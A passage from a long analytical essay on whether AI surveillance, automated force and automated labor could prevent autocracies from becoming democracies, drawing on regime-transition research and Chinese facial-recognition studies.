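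When new democracies relapse into autocracy, each prevented transition means fewer lost years of democracy. Zambia's recovery in 2022 lasted about three years, so without it, Zambians would have lost those three years rather than a permanent democracy, not counting any later recovery. In the formula for the loss, relapses lower T, the number of years of democracy that each transition would have brought.

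### Simulating democracy to 2100

Past rates of democratization are a guide to a future without AI only if their causes stay much the same. David Randahl, a researcher at Uppsala University, tested whether those causes had been stable so far. Waves of democratization might mean that the causes keep changing, but waves could also arise by chance while the causes stay the same, because a revolution or coup in one country makes others more likely nearby.

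Randahl built a simulation that moves every independent country forward one month at a time from 1791. For each month, the program first draws at random whether a country has a coup, a liberalization, another kind of regime change or none. It then draws whether the country's democracy score rises, falls or stays the same, and finally by how much.

The odds come from the historical record and depend on how recently the country changed its regime and on recent events in its region and the world. For example, a country that has just had a revolution is likely to see further upheaval, while an old regime tends to last. The program updates every country after each month, so the effects of a chance event in one country can spread to others. Apart from the dates on which countries gained independence, the simulation includes no outside influences such as economic growth, population change or technology.

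Across 1,000 runs, the simulated history broadly resembled the real one. The average democracy score changed by similar amounts in both over periods of one to ten years. The median run had five waves of democratization and five of autocratization, compared with three and four in reality, both well within the simulations' normal range. Randahl concludes that the evidence is not strong enough to reject a stable process.

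The recent decline fits the model less well. About a third of the runs had some wave of autocratization after 2000, but only 1.4 percent of all runs had one as deep as the real one. Randahl calls this rare but not implausible. That seems generous, because we would also expect such a rare result if conditions had changed around 2000 in a way the model leaves out. But he chose to test for this decline after seeing it happen, and almost any specific event looks unlikely when picked out afterwards.

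Randahl then ran the simulation from 2024 to 2100. In the median run, the average democracy score first passes its 2010 peak in 2042, though this date is rough and the paper's introduction gives 2055. In 34 percent of runs, the score does not pass that peak by 2100. The world ends more democratic than in 2023 in 62 percent of runs, but above the 2010 level in only 45 percent. In a quarter of runs, the current decline doesn't reach its lowest point until 2034 or later.

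These projections exclude AI by design, so they are close to the forecast on which the foreclosure argument depends. Without AI, global democracy would probably have recovered slowly and unevenly. The projections don't support the view that democracy was bound to spread or the view that democratization was over.

The global average can also stay flat while many countries change regime. If two autocracies become democracies each year and two democracies become autocracies, the average stays the same, but people in many countries gain democracy for a time. AI could prevent all those gains even if the world as a whole would never have become more democratic. Randahl's paper does not report how many transitions occur in the simulations, and it gives Fiji the same weight as China, so we cannot use it to estimate d, the share of people whose countries would have democratized.

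The easiest cases may also have democratized already, during the third wave. In *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Levitsky and Way argue that by about 2010 few autocracies were left in which one would have expected democratization, and that observers mistook the end of an unusually fast expansion for the start of a decline. Their account is more optimistic about existing democracies than V-Dem's, but it weakens the foreclosure argument. If the remaining autocracies are harder to democratize, the average rate since 1970 overestimates how many would become democracies without AI.

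### Does economic growth bring democracy?

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that rich countries were more likely to be democracies than poor ones. Many people inferred that autocracies would democratize as they grew richer, an idea known as modernization theory. If so, rising incomes in China, Vietnam and elsewhere should make transitions to democracy more frequent.

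Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi challenged that inference in "Modernization: Theories and Facts" (1997). They pointed out that rich countries could be mostly democratic even if wealth did not make autocracies more likely to democratize. Suppose autocracies become democracies at random, whatever their income. If poor democracies soon collapse and rich ones never do, democracies will build up among the rich countries over time.

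Their data for 1950 to 1990 fitted this explanation. No democracy had fallen in a country with an income per person above Argentina's in 1975, which was about $6,000 in 1985 prices. Dictatorships became more likely to fall as incomes rose towards that level, but greater wealth beyond it made them more stable.

In "Endogenous Democratization" (2003), Carles Boix and Susan Stokes replied that data starting in 1950 began too late. By then, many countries had already grown rich and become democracies, so the rich autocracies left in the data were the ones that had resisted democratization. Boix and Stokes extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century and found that higher income made a transition to democracy more likely and also helped democracies survive.

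Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors raised a different objection in "Income and Democracy" (2008). Switzerland is richer and more democratic than Egypt, but differences that go back centuries may explain both. To rule out such differences, they compared each country with itself over time. If growth brings democracy, a country whose income rises faster than others' should become more democratic. They found no such effect, and suggested that events long ago had set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy. This is a demanding test, though, because it ignores the large differences between countries and could miss an effect that takes several decades to appear.

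Without AI, growth should make today's autocracies more likely to democratize if Boix and Stokes are right, but there is no reason to expect this effect if Acemoglu and his co-authors are right. Przeworski and Limongi's findings imply that growth would help a country stay democratic once it had become a democracy by some other means. Hungary fits these findings poorly, because it was far richer when its democracy broke down, by V-Dem's classification, than Argentina was in 1975.

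China is the most important test so far of whether economic growth leads to democracy. In 1996 the Stanford economist Henry Rowen predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015. South Korea and Taiwan had recently democratized after decades of fast growth, and China's economy was growing just as quickly. By 2007 he was more cautious and expected Freedom House to rate China Partly Free by 2015 and Free by 2025. China's economy kept growing, but Freedom House still rates the country Not Free, and V-Dem places it among the least democratic in the world.

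Rowen was wrong to give a date, but China may still have had some chance of democratizing. If its chance had been 2 percent every year from 1996 to 2026, it would more likely than not have remained an autocracy throughout. If its chance had been 1 percent a year, the probability of no transition would have been about 74 percent. One country's failure to democratize over three decades is therefore evidence against a forecast that growth makes democracy inevitable, but we can't tell from it whether the yearly chance was small or zero.

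### Hungary and Bangladesh

Hungary and Bangladesh both started 2026 as autocracies with national elections scheduled for that year. Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, came to power in 2010, and V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. In Bangladesh, protesters forced out the long-serving prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in 2024, and an unelected interim government took over. In 2025, before voters had chosen a new government, V-Dem moved the country down to closed autocracy, its lowest category.

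Hungary's election on 12 April tested how far an electoral autocracy can skew an election in its favor and still risk losing. Shortly before the vote, Re: Russia reported that most polls put the opposition party, Tisza, 8 to 13 percentage points ahead, although pollsters aligned with the ruling party, Fidesz, showed Fidesz leading. Fidesz had redrawn the constituencies so much that Tisza needed to win the popular vote by about 6 points to gain a majority of seats. Such redistricting is a serious abuse, but a popular opposition can overcome it.

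Even after an opposition wins an election, the transition to democracy takes time. V-Dem's ratings cover more than elections, and those for 2026 are not due until 2027. Poland's voters replaced their government in 2023, but two years later the country's democracy score was still below its 2015 level.

If Bangladesh and Hungary both became democracies, the number of people living under autocracy would fall by about 3 percent. Nearly all of that fall would come from Bangladesh, which has more than 170 million people, compared with fewer than 10 million in Hungary. Two transitions in a year would be weak evidence about the underlying rate, because even if each of the world's 92 autocracies had only a 1 percent chance of becoming a democracy each year, two or more should do so in about one year out of four.

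### A range for the transition rate

Without AI, a defensible estimate is that 1 to 2 percent of autocracies would become democracies each year. A rate of 2 percent would require the next decades to resemble the whole period since 1970, including the collapse of the Soviet bloc, and most attempts at democratization to succeed. A rate of 1 percent is close to the actual rate since 2012. The lower end seems more likely because so few countries are now democratizing and the autocracies most likely to democratize may already have done so.

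Any effect of AI on the recent record is probably small, so the record can still be used as a forecast without AI. The number of democratizing countries had already fallen to 18 by 2012, before facial recognition and similar tools were in wide use, and it has stayed near that level since.

Countries differ widely from the average, and these differences affect d. If every autocracy had a 1 percent chance per year of becoming a democracy, about 63 percent would do so within a century. If half had a 2 percent chance and the other half had none, the average would still be 1 percent at the start, but only about 43 percent would become democracies in that time.

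China's chances of democratizing could be far above or below the average. It has no recent democracy to restore and no national election that the opposition could win, both of which suggest a rate well below 1 percent per year. But it is much richer than most autocracies were when they democratized, which should raise its chances, based on Boix and Stokes's evidence. Any estimate from almost zero to about 2 percent per year is defensible.

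## By what routes do autocracies end, and which could AI close?

A dictator can lose power without his regime ending, and a regime can end without democracy following. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over the regime. When mass protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, clerics replaced his monarchy with another autocracy. Protesters also drove out Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia in 2011, but members of the old elite then helped move the country towards democracy. AI forecloses democratization only if it prevents outcomes like Tunisia's. If AI had kept the Shah in power, Iranians would have lived under his autocracy instead of the clerics'.

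*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz) finds that about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies between 1946 and 2010 ended the regime, and that more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Out of 100 leadership changes, therefore, the regime survived about 55, and at most about 22 led to democracy. The odds of democracy have improved since the Cold War, but they are lower where one man controlled policy, where force drove the rulers out, or where the collapse was violent.

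The ways dictators usually fall may therefore differ from the ways countries usually democratize. The best count of how dictators fall is in Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, which covers 303 who lost power between 1946 and 2008 by clearly identifiable means outside the rules. It excludes natural deaths, elections and hereditary successions. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

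In *Democracy by mistake* (2020), Treisman examined 270 episodes of democratization since 1800, using eight definitions of the term, to determine whether the rulers had meant to give up power. On average across the definitions, rulers chose democracy deliberately in 23 percent of cases. In 3 percent, opponents overthrew them although they had made no clear error. In the other 74 percent, they made at least one mistake that weakened their hold on power. A decision counts as a mistake if another feasible course would have given the ruler better odds, even if he lacked the information to see it.

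The table shows the share of democratizations that each kind of mistake probably contributed to. The shares overlap because in half the cases the rulers made two or more of these mistakes.

| Rulers' mistake | Average share | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% | 19–30% |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% | 16–29% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% | 19–27% |
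| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% | 15–23% |
| A major failure of foreign policy, such as a lost war | 17% | 14–25% |
| Alienating civilian allies | 15% | 12–22% |
| Refusing concessions that could have calmed unrest | 13% | 9–15% |
| Failing to repress, monitor or censor opponents | 12% | 10–15% |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% | 8–12% |
| Choosing a leader who reforms or cannot defend the regime | 8% | 7–12% |

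Treisman's figures don't show what share of transitions AI could prevent. He studied only countries that democratized, so his data cannot show how often rulers made the same mistakes and stayed in power. And a ruler who avoids one mistake may still fall because of another.

### Coups and elite splits

Insiders removed more than six times as many dictators as popular uprisings did. Svolik calls any such removal a coup, whether or not soldiers carried it out. Coups of this kind removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and brought Ben Ali to power in 1987.

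Svolik explains why coups are so common. A dictator needs allies to govern, but no court can make him keep his promises to them, so their only protection is the threat to replace him. If he takes a little more power than they agreed to, they have to decide whether to risk a revolt that might fail, and sometimes they do nothing. A dictator who gets away with this several times may become too strong for them to threaten. Such rulers rarely fall to their allies. Saddam Hussein fell to an invasion and Muammar Gaddafi to an uprising, while Stalin died of a stroke.

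AI could help more dictators reach that point. Plotters have to find out which of their colleagues would join them, and every approach risks exposure. Software that compares officers' calls, movements and payments could flag unusual contacts between them, and a ruler could then transfer or arrest a few people before they had a plan. Present tools are enough for this. Treisman thinks a little more surveillance, or more attention to soldiers' grievances, could have prevented several of the coups in his cases.

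It is less clear that preventing coups would prevent much democratization, since most coups replace one autocrat with another. But there have been so many coups that the small proportion leading to democracy adds up to a significant number of transitions. Alienating the army contributed to more democratizations than any other mistake by autocrats. In Paraguay, Alfredo Stroessner angered his officers by grooming his son to succeed him, then reshuffled the disloyal ones but left them in command of troops. They overthrew him in 1989. The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 also opened the way to democracy.

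*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records how more than 1,900 regimes ended, including democracies. Coups ended regimes most often in the 1960s and 1970s and have become much rarer since, a decline that began before AI could have affected it. AI surveillance would still leave the risk of a coup by the insiders who run it.

### Mass protest and the hunt for organizers

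Uprisings and public pressure account for only about a fifth of the exits in Svolik's count, but protest matters much more for democratization. Historians mention popular mobilization before 75 to 84 percent of the democratizations in Treisman's cases. Protest is also becoming more important. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that the Arab Spring was part of a wider rise in the use of protest to change regimes. Djuve and colleagues found that in the decade before 2016, uprisings ended regimes almost as often as at the earlier peaks around 1848 and in the 1920s. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that about half of the mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, roughly twice the rate for violent ones.

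Some uprisings would probably have succeeded whatever the ruler did. Treisman gives the example of Ecuador in the 1930s in *Democracy by Mistake*, an essay in Asterisk magazine. During the Great Depression, protests and strikes forced out a president who had won by fraud, and an unusually free election followed. The winner then declared himself dictator, and the army soon removed him.

First, AI could close this route by finding organizers before they can coordinate. Many people who hate a government will protest only if they expect a crowd, because police can easily arrest a hundred protesters but not a hundred thousand. An organizer has to persuade them that others will come, usually by naming a time and place and passing the word through people they trust. The government can therefore prevent a mass protest by stopping these few organizers from making opposition visible to everyone else,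 even if it changes no one's opinion.

Surveillance used to require many informants and analysts, and secret police could read only so many reports. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post, argues that AI removes this limit because software can search camera footage, messages, bank records and location data together. According to a 2019 Carnegie Endowment index cited in the post, at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance, 64 of them with facial recognition. In American government tests, face-matching software became about twenty times better at searching databases between 2014 and 2018.

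A modest improvement in detection can make a large difference to a group. Suppose twenty people spend six months planning a protest, and the police have a 1 percent chance each month of discovering any one of them. The chance that all twenty stay hidden is about 30 percent. If software raises the monthly chance to 3 percent, the group's chance of staying hidden falls below 3 percent. (The figures are illustrative and treat each discovery as independent.)

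By quietly detaining a few organizers early, a government may also avoid having to decide later whether to shoot at a crowd. That choice is dangerous because killings can provoke larger protests. In Bangladesh in 1990, police killed several students and a professor, and the nationwide protests that followed brought down President Hussain Muhammad Ershad. Violence of this kind contributed to 22 percent of the democratizations in Treisman's study.

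However, a failure to repress, monitor or censor the opposition contributed to only 12 percent of cases. In many of the others, the government knew who its opponents were and handled them badly. Some crowds also turn on a government without opposition organizers. In December 1989, the Romanian government called a rally in Bucharest so that Nicolae Ceauşescu could condemn riots in another city, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. Better surveillance might have warned him not to hold the rally, but it couldn't have identified opposition organizers, because the government had assembled the crowd itself.

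### The soldier who refuses to fire

Ceauşescu offered the crowd higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse it. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against the population. Soldiers arrested Ceauşescu within three days, and a military court had him and his wife shot.

Nearly every successful uprising depends on enough soldiers refusing to defend the regime, because an unarmed crowd cannot defeat an army that is willing to keep killing. Some soldiers refuse because they would rather not shoot, others because they think the regime is finished and don't want to be the last to defend it. Each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do, so a few refusals can quickly become a general collapse. To prevent this, dictators pay soldiers better, create special units and recruit from loyal regions.

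Automated police and armies would replace many of these individual choices with one command. Unlike soldiers, drones have no relatives in the crowd and no fear of being tried after a revolution. If machines did most of the work of controlling streets and guarding buildings, a ruler could survive with the loyalty of a few hundred commanders and technicians instead of tens of thousands of soldiers, and the smaller group would be easier to pay, watch and threaten. The same machines could protect him against coups, because officers who command no troops would have little force to use against him.

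This mechanism could close more routes than surveillance could, but it depends on AI and robots that do not yet exist. Drones can already watch a crowd or kill people in it. Policing a city also involves searching apartments, clearing barricades and making arrests, and no country has machines that can do this without large numbers of people. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* treats military control as the most speculative of its three dangers, and concedes that an automated army would still need maintenance, supply chains and organization. It cites the American military's Replicator program as a sign of the move toward automation. That program aimed to field several thousand autonomous systems, enough to be useful in a war but far too few to occupy a large country.

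Opponents may also get such weapons. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel 2026) reports a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside the state within two decades. That could make revolt harder to suppress, but a country where many armed groups have these weapons seems more likely to have a civil war than a democratic transition. Geddes and her coauthors' finding about violent collapses supports this.

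The few hundred people controlling an automated force may be no easier to keep loyal than an army. Each would have far more power than a conscript, so one defection could bring down the ruler. Automated force probably makes a popular uprising much harder, but it may only shift the danger of a coup to a smaller group.

### Elections and other miscalculations

Mishandled elections and referendums contributed to 22 percent of the democratizations in Treisman's study. Augusto Pinochet, Chile's military ruler, was sure he would win his 1988 plebiscite and was "stunned and enraged" when he lost. His advisers had avoided fraud because they had watched a stolen election ruin Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines two years earlier. Pinochet reportedly demanded a state of emergency after the vote, but the other members of the junta refused.

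AI might have given him a better forecast, since people who fear the government often lie to pollsters, and their searches, purchases and private messages may reveal their views more accurately. It could also have helped him win, for example by tailoring propaganda to undecided voters and finding the opposition's best local organizers. Governments can already do some of this. In an electoral autocracy, where a single defeat can remove the ruler, even a swing of a few points could prevent a transition.

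A forecast is useful only if the ruler can act on it. Chile's constitution required the plebiscite, and Pinochet would have needed the junta's support to cancel it. Kenya's Daniel arap Moi lost control of the succession in 2002 in a different way. He backed the untested Uhuru Kenyatta over senior figures in his party, who defected and helped the opposition win. Moi didn't need software to learn that they were angry, because they could have told him themselves.

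Rulers have often had good information and ignored it. In 1848 Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France to give the vote to another fifty or a hundred thousand people. The king refused because he would lose his majority, and revolutionaries overthrew him. In Mali, Moussa Traoré's ministers warned him of unrest, and he accused them of panicking for nothing. He lost power in 1991. AI can correct errors that come from missing information, but it will do less for a ruler who ignores what his advisers tell him.

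Treisman also suggests that a mistake leads to democracy only under certain conditions. Where society and the economy could sustain either democracy or autocracy, a mistake can tip a country from one to the other. Elsewhere, the same mistake just brings in a new dictator. Better advice for autocrats would therefore prevent the most transitions in countries that were already close to democracy.

### Bargained reform and the need for workers

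Some rulers share power because they think they would lose more by refusing. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson set out the best-known model of this choice in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In the model, a small rich elite rules a large poor majority that wants to redistribute wealth but usually cannot organize. Now and then an economic crisis or another shock brings people into the streets, and the elite has to respond.

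The elite has three options. It can repress the protesters, losing K, which includes the damage done and the risk of failure. It can promise them money. Or it can give them the vote, which costs it D, the extra taxes that a democratic majority will impose from then on. If it does nothing and a revolution succeeds, it loses R, which may be everything it has.

Paying off the protesters would usually cost the elite least, but they have no reason to trust a promise of continued payments, because the elite can stop paying once they go home. The vote solves this problem by giving the majority a lasting say over taxes. So the elite democratizes when its promises are not believable and democracy would cost it less than either repression or revolution. If democracy would cost the elite 30 percent of its income, repression 40 percent and revolution 100 percent, it will concede the vote. If automated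 police reduce the cost of repression to 10 percent, it will repress the protesters instead.

In this model, people who can often threaten revolt may accept money instead of the vote, because the elite has to keep paying them. If the chance comes only once in a generation, they will insist on the vote, because one round of payments is worth little. So if AI surveillance makes unrest rarer but not impossible, it makes the elite's promises less believable and raises the stakes of any protest that does break out. The elite has no reason to concede at all only if the threat disappears or repression becomes very cheap.

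Ben Garfinkel used this model to explain why democracy became common only in the past two centuries, after some five thousand years in which nearly all states were dictatorships. In farming societies, elites had much to fear from the vote because their wealth was in land, which a new government could easily divide among the poor. Industrialization lowered D. Factories are harder to divide than estates, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Owners also need skilled workers, so they benefit from some of the things voters want, such as schools. Industrialization also raised K and R, because workers gathered in cities, where they could organize, states needed them as soldiers, and strikes and riots could disrupt a whole supply chain.

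Automation could reverse this. If machines did nearly all the work more cheaply than people, a strike would barely hurt the elite, refusing conscription would not weaken the army, and educating the population would no longer make the elite richer. Most people would live on welfare while a few lived on investments, so voters would gain more from heavy redistribution, which would also damage production less than it does now. D would rise while K and R fell. Garfinkel described democracy as flourishing in the period between industrialization and widespread automation. He stressed that such theories are hard to confirm, but said that if he had to bet, he would bet against democracy.

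The argument applies most directly to existing autocracies. An autocrat would only have to keep refusing people the vote, while a democratic elite would have to take it away from people who already have it, perhaps against courts and parties that defend it. Autocrats who have not made concessions before automation arrives might never have to.

#### How often has this bargain produced democracy?

The historical record gives the model little direct support. The model predicts that people will protest with economic demands, rulers will respond by giving them political rights, redistribution will increase, the protesters will go home, and autocracy will not soon return. Treisman checked each democratization for these events and found that probably only about 5 percent of cases fit. The clearest is South Africa in 1994, where the white elite may well have feared revolution and the settlement explicitly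 included redistribution. Other researchers applied looser tests. David Art found significant evidence that fear of revolution led to wider voting rights in only 2 of 16 Western cases. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found conflict over redistribution in about half of 78 transitions between 1980 and 2008, but did not test whether reform served as a promise of future payments.

The evidence is no stronger for the related claim that rulers extend the vote in exchange for military service. Many European countries extended the vote around major wars, and von Knebel interprets this as such an exchange. Treisman also found war, civil war or a serious threat of it in 23 to 45 percent of democratizations, depending on the definition. But the share in which rulers granted rights to motivate the people who had to fight was below 5 percent.

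Automated labor could prevent more than one transition in twenty, because Treisman's test is for a particular bargain and people can use their economic importance in other ways. Strikers may bring down a government that never offers them anything. Businesses may abandon a ruler because unrest is ruining them. The opposition may be strong enough to force a deadlock, after which both sides agree on new rules. Treisman found such a compromise in 16 percent of cases on average, including Poland in 1989 and Uruguay's agreement between generals and politicians in 1984. All of these outcomes would be less likely if rulers no longer needed workers.

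Some bargains would survive, because rulers also have reasons to negotiate that are unrelated to workers. In about two-thirds of the cases where rulers chose democracy deliberately, none of the theories Treisman tested explains why, and their reasons included foreign occupation and international pressure. Personal safety may matter too. Geddes and colleagues studied what happened to leaders who lost office when their regimes fell. Among leaders of party-based regimes, 80 percent avoided exile, prison and death if democracy followed, compared with 36 percent if a new autocracy did. For rulers who governed personally, the figures were 36 and 16 percent, which may be why they seldom negotiate. A dictator who expects to lose power eventually has good reason to arrange a democratic exit, and AI would remove that reason only if it made him believe he would never fall.

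#### Oil states as a partial test

Oil already gives some governments an income that does not depend on their people's work, so they can pay for an army and a welfare state while taxing citizens very little. If Garfinkel is right, such governments should be unusually hard to democratize.

The Gulf monarchies fit this prediction. They are still autocracies even though they are much richer than most countries were when they democratized. Von Knebel attributes this partly to their wealth coming from oil. An oil field can't be moved abroad to escape taxes, so whoever controls it has more to fear from a democratic majority. He suggests that automated autocracies could copy the Gulf states by giving citizens basic services, and that the resulting public support could make them the most stable autocracies.

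Other oil states fit Garfinkel's argument less well. The Shah fell despite enormous oil revenues, in part because oil workers went on strike. Gaddafi also fell despite such revenues, although his opponents needed NATO's air power to defeat him. Neither ruler needed most taxpayers, but the Shah depended on oil workers, and both needed soldiers who would fight for them. Full automation would remove more of this dependence than oil ever has, so the two cases are weak evidence against the argument. They are better evidence that partial automation, which leaves a few essential workers in place, would not make a ruler safe.

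The Gulf states are also weak evidence in its favor. They were monarchies before they were rich, and powerful foreign allies have protected several of them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so oil seems at most to strengthen the existing regime.

An oil state earns money from foreigners, while an autocracy that rents AI from an American or Chinese company has to pay them. The profits from automation may go mainly to the countries that own the models and the chips. In a poor autocracy, workers could lose their bargaining power without the government gaining any new income. The workers would suffer, but the ruler would not have a Gulf monarch's means of buying support.

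### Defeat in war

Foreign-policy failures contributed to 17 percent of the democratizations in Treisman's study, and most of the well-known failures were lost wars. Sometimes the winner imposes a new system, as the United States did in Japan. More often defeat discredits the rulers at home. General Leopoldo Galtieri of Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to restore the army's honor and distract people from the economy. He thought a British military response "absolutely improbable". After Argentina surrendered, violent protests split the armed forces and Galtieri resigned. His successor saw no alternative to handing power back to civilians.

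AI could make it rarer for autocracies to end through defeat in war. It might warn rulers against wars they would lose, or help them win more of the wars they fight. Von Knebel notes that democracies have won a large share of their wars, partly through better technology and more motivated soldiers, and he thinks automation could erode both advantages. A ruler with an automated army would also have less to fear from angry veterans and grieving families.

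But the other side will have AI too, and AI can't help both sides win. Galtieri misjudged Margaret Thatcher's resolve, which data about ships would not have revealed. If AI systems shift the military balance quickly and unpredictably, rulers may misjudge wars more often. Even the best surveillance doesn't protect a government from a stronger army, so this route depends less than any other on what a government can do to its own population.

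### Death and succession

Most autocratic regimes survive their leader's natural death, though one might expect them to be weakest then. In the records that Djuve and colleagues compiled, it is among the rarest ways for a regime to end. Iran's theocracy, for example, outlived its founder, Ruhollah Khomeini, who died in 1989. The people around a dying ruler usually have a strong common interest in agreeing on a successor, since they could all lose their positions, and perhaps their lives, if the regime fell.

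Stephen Clare raises a popular worry about AI, that a system could carry on a dead dictator's aims. This worry seems less important if regimes already survive their leaders' deaths without such a system.

The bigger danger to a regime is what the successor later does. Francisco Franco believed he had left everything "well tied" in Spain, with hardliners in the main institutions and Prince Juan Carlos as his heir. After Franco's death in 1975, the new king decided that the monarchy needed modern political institutions, and his prime minister, Adolfo Suárez, dismantled the dictatorship. Lee Teng-hui did much the same in Taiwan, and furious veterans of his party later expelled him. Such leaders, together with some who were weak, contributed to 8 percent of democratizations in Treisman's study.

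Succession may matter more than that figure suggests. In a separate article, Treisman found that higher income tends to bring moves towards democracy only after the sitting dictator leaves office. Reformers at the head of an autocracy tend either to democratize or to lose power quickly, so rulers who have lasted for decades are rarely reformers. On this view, growth can prepare a country for democracy for years without visible effect, until a change of leader lets it happen. If AI kept the same person in power or the same priorities in force forever, that change would never come. The loss would be greatest in autocracies that are already fairly rich, such as China.

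A party could use today's tools to screen possible successors by searching decades of their messages and contacts for signs of liberal views. This might catch a secret democrat, but it would miss a leader whose views change in office. Mikhail Gorbachev's colleagues chose him because he seemed loyal. He hoped to save the Soviet system by reinvigorating the Communist Party and making socialism more humane, but his reforms helped to destroy it.

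Clare's AI executor would deal with both kinds of successor, but it is much further from existing. It would have to apply a dead dictator's wishes to situations he never imagined, such as a new kind of war or a split in the party. It would also have to control enough force to overrule living officials and stop them from changing its instructions. The heirs would have good reason to prevent this, since they would lose power to a machine they could not bargain with. The dictator would have to put the system in control while he was still alive and trust it not to remove him.

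### How far automation has come

Governments can already use AI to track organizers, watch officers, screen successors and target voters. They cannot yet do without soldiers or workers. In his July 2026 paper, von Knebel judged that drones were unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term, though they would reduce the number a government needs. He cites studies from 2010 and 2014 for this, so it is only a rough guide to the technology. For the civilian economy, *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* cites the growing share of American growth that comes from investment in AI, but acknowledges that this does not show workers have become economically irrelevant.

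The order in which these capabilities arrive affects how much democratization AI could prevent. While governments have good surveillance but still need people to fire the guns and run the economy, AI mainly makes opposition harder to organize. A crowd that forms can still win if soldiers refuse to shoot, and a strike can still bring the country to a halt. In the loss formula, c (the share of transitions that AI prevents) could be substantial in this period but is unlikely to approach one. It could come close only if rulers also automated force and labor, and even then they could lose a war or fall out with the people who control the machines.

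## What does the evidence show about AI and autocratic survival so far?

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from Chinese police contracts, and it concerns protests rather than regime survival. Cross-country studies come closer to measuring survival, but their results are weaker. None of the research described here measures whether AI has made autocracies less likely to become democracies.

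### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province, northeastern China, hired an AI company to expand its identity database. The contract required facial recognition covering at least 30 million people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched nearly 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms. They compared these purchases with records of local unrest from 2014 to 2020, which included 9,267 protests, public demands and threats. The records came from GDELT, which uses software to extract events from news reports.

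Comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading, because police buy AI where there is unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a county and a province) rose by one standard deviation, the number of facial-recognition contracts signed by police rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Places with more AI could therefore have more unrest even if AI was preventing some of it.

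Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. When protests break out in several cities on the same day, a thunderstorm may change what happens in one but not the others. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest, given whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether weather that favored unrest led to less of it where police had already bought more AI.

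Weather that makes unrest more likely had a smaller effect in prefectures where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, an increase of one standard deviation in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, the rise was about 0.69, a quarter less. Beraja and colleagues estimate that the effect fell by half where police had bought AI and high-resolution cameras together. Cameras alone did not reduce it, so much of the reduction seems to come from the software.

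Two checks make it less likely that the result arose only because better-run local governments both buy AI and have fewer protests. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, and the result changed little when the researchers accounted for how many police officers each place had hired. But police still chose where to buy AI, and they may have taken other measures there that the data don't include.

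The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest version of the analysis, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. Recorded unrest was also very uneven, averaging 2.4 events per prefecture per quarter with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a few restless prefectures account for much of the variation. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, though the results were similar for protests, demands and threats taken separately.

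The one-quarter reduction applies to the extra unrest that came with unrest-prone weather, not to the total number of protests. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI had only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, which is close to zero. The true effect may be larger, since police bought AI where they expected more trouble. But the study's evidence on the total amount of unrest is much weaker than its evidence on how places respond to a shock, which is convincing.

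The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, including almost 40 percent of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang, where the government has used surveillance most intensively against the Uyghur population. All the prefectures are also in one country, whose regime survived throughout. Beraja and colleagues therefore don't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

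### What governments do with better information

Earlier evidence from China concerns the government's behavior rather than the public's. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studied the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China's central government began funding in 2001. The first phase built population databases and tools for tracking identity cards and internet use, and the second added street cameras. The police later began adding facial recognition and other AI.

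Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could use a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if arrests of activists rose by five in counties that completed the system and by two over the same years in counties that had not, Xu would attribute the difference of three to the system. This assumes that arrests would otherwise have risen equally in both groups.

Xu found that counties with the system spent more on public security and less on welfare, agriculture and other public goods. They also arrested more political activists. His explanation is that a dictator usually knows that some people hate the regime but not which ones. One response is to provide services for everyone, so that people with milder grievances stay at home and the committed opponents can't gather a crowd. Once surveillance identifies the committed opponents, the government can arrest them and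 spend less on services.

Xu's findings are evidence against the view, held by some political scientists, that a government with better information about its people would make more concessions. But this evidence depends on the order in which counties received the system. If the authorities built it first where they expected more opposition, arrests might have risen there anyway. Xu tried to correct for this by comparing counties with similar histories, which works only for differences that appear in his data.

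Foreclosure would be more likely if the arrests Xu measured take the place of reforms that might have led toward democracy. But a government that cuts services to pay for surveillance also gives moderate citizens more reason to join a protest. If the surveillance then fails to stop the organizers, the government could face a larger crowd than before. Xu measured spending and arrests, so his study can't show which effect is larger.

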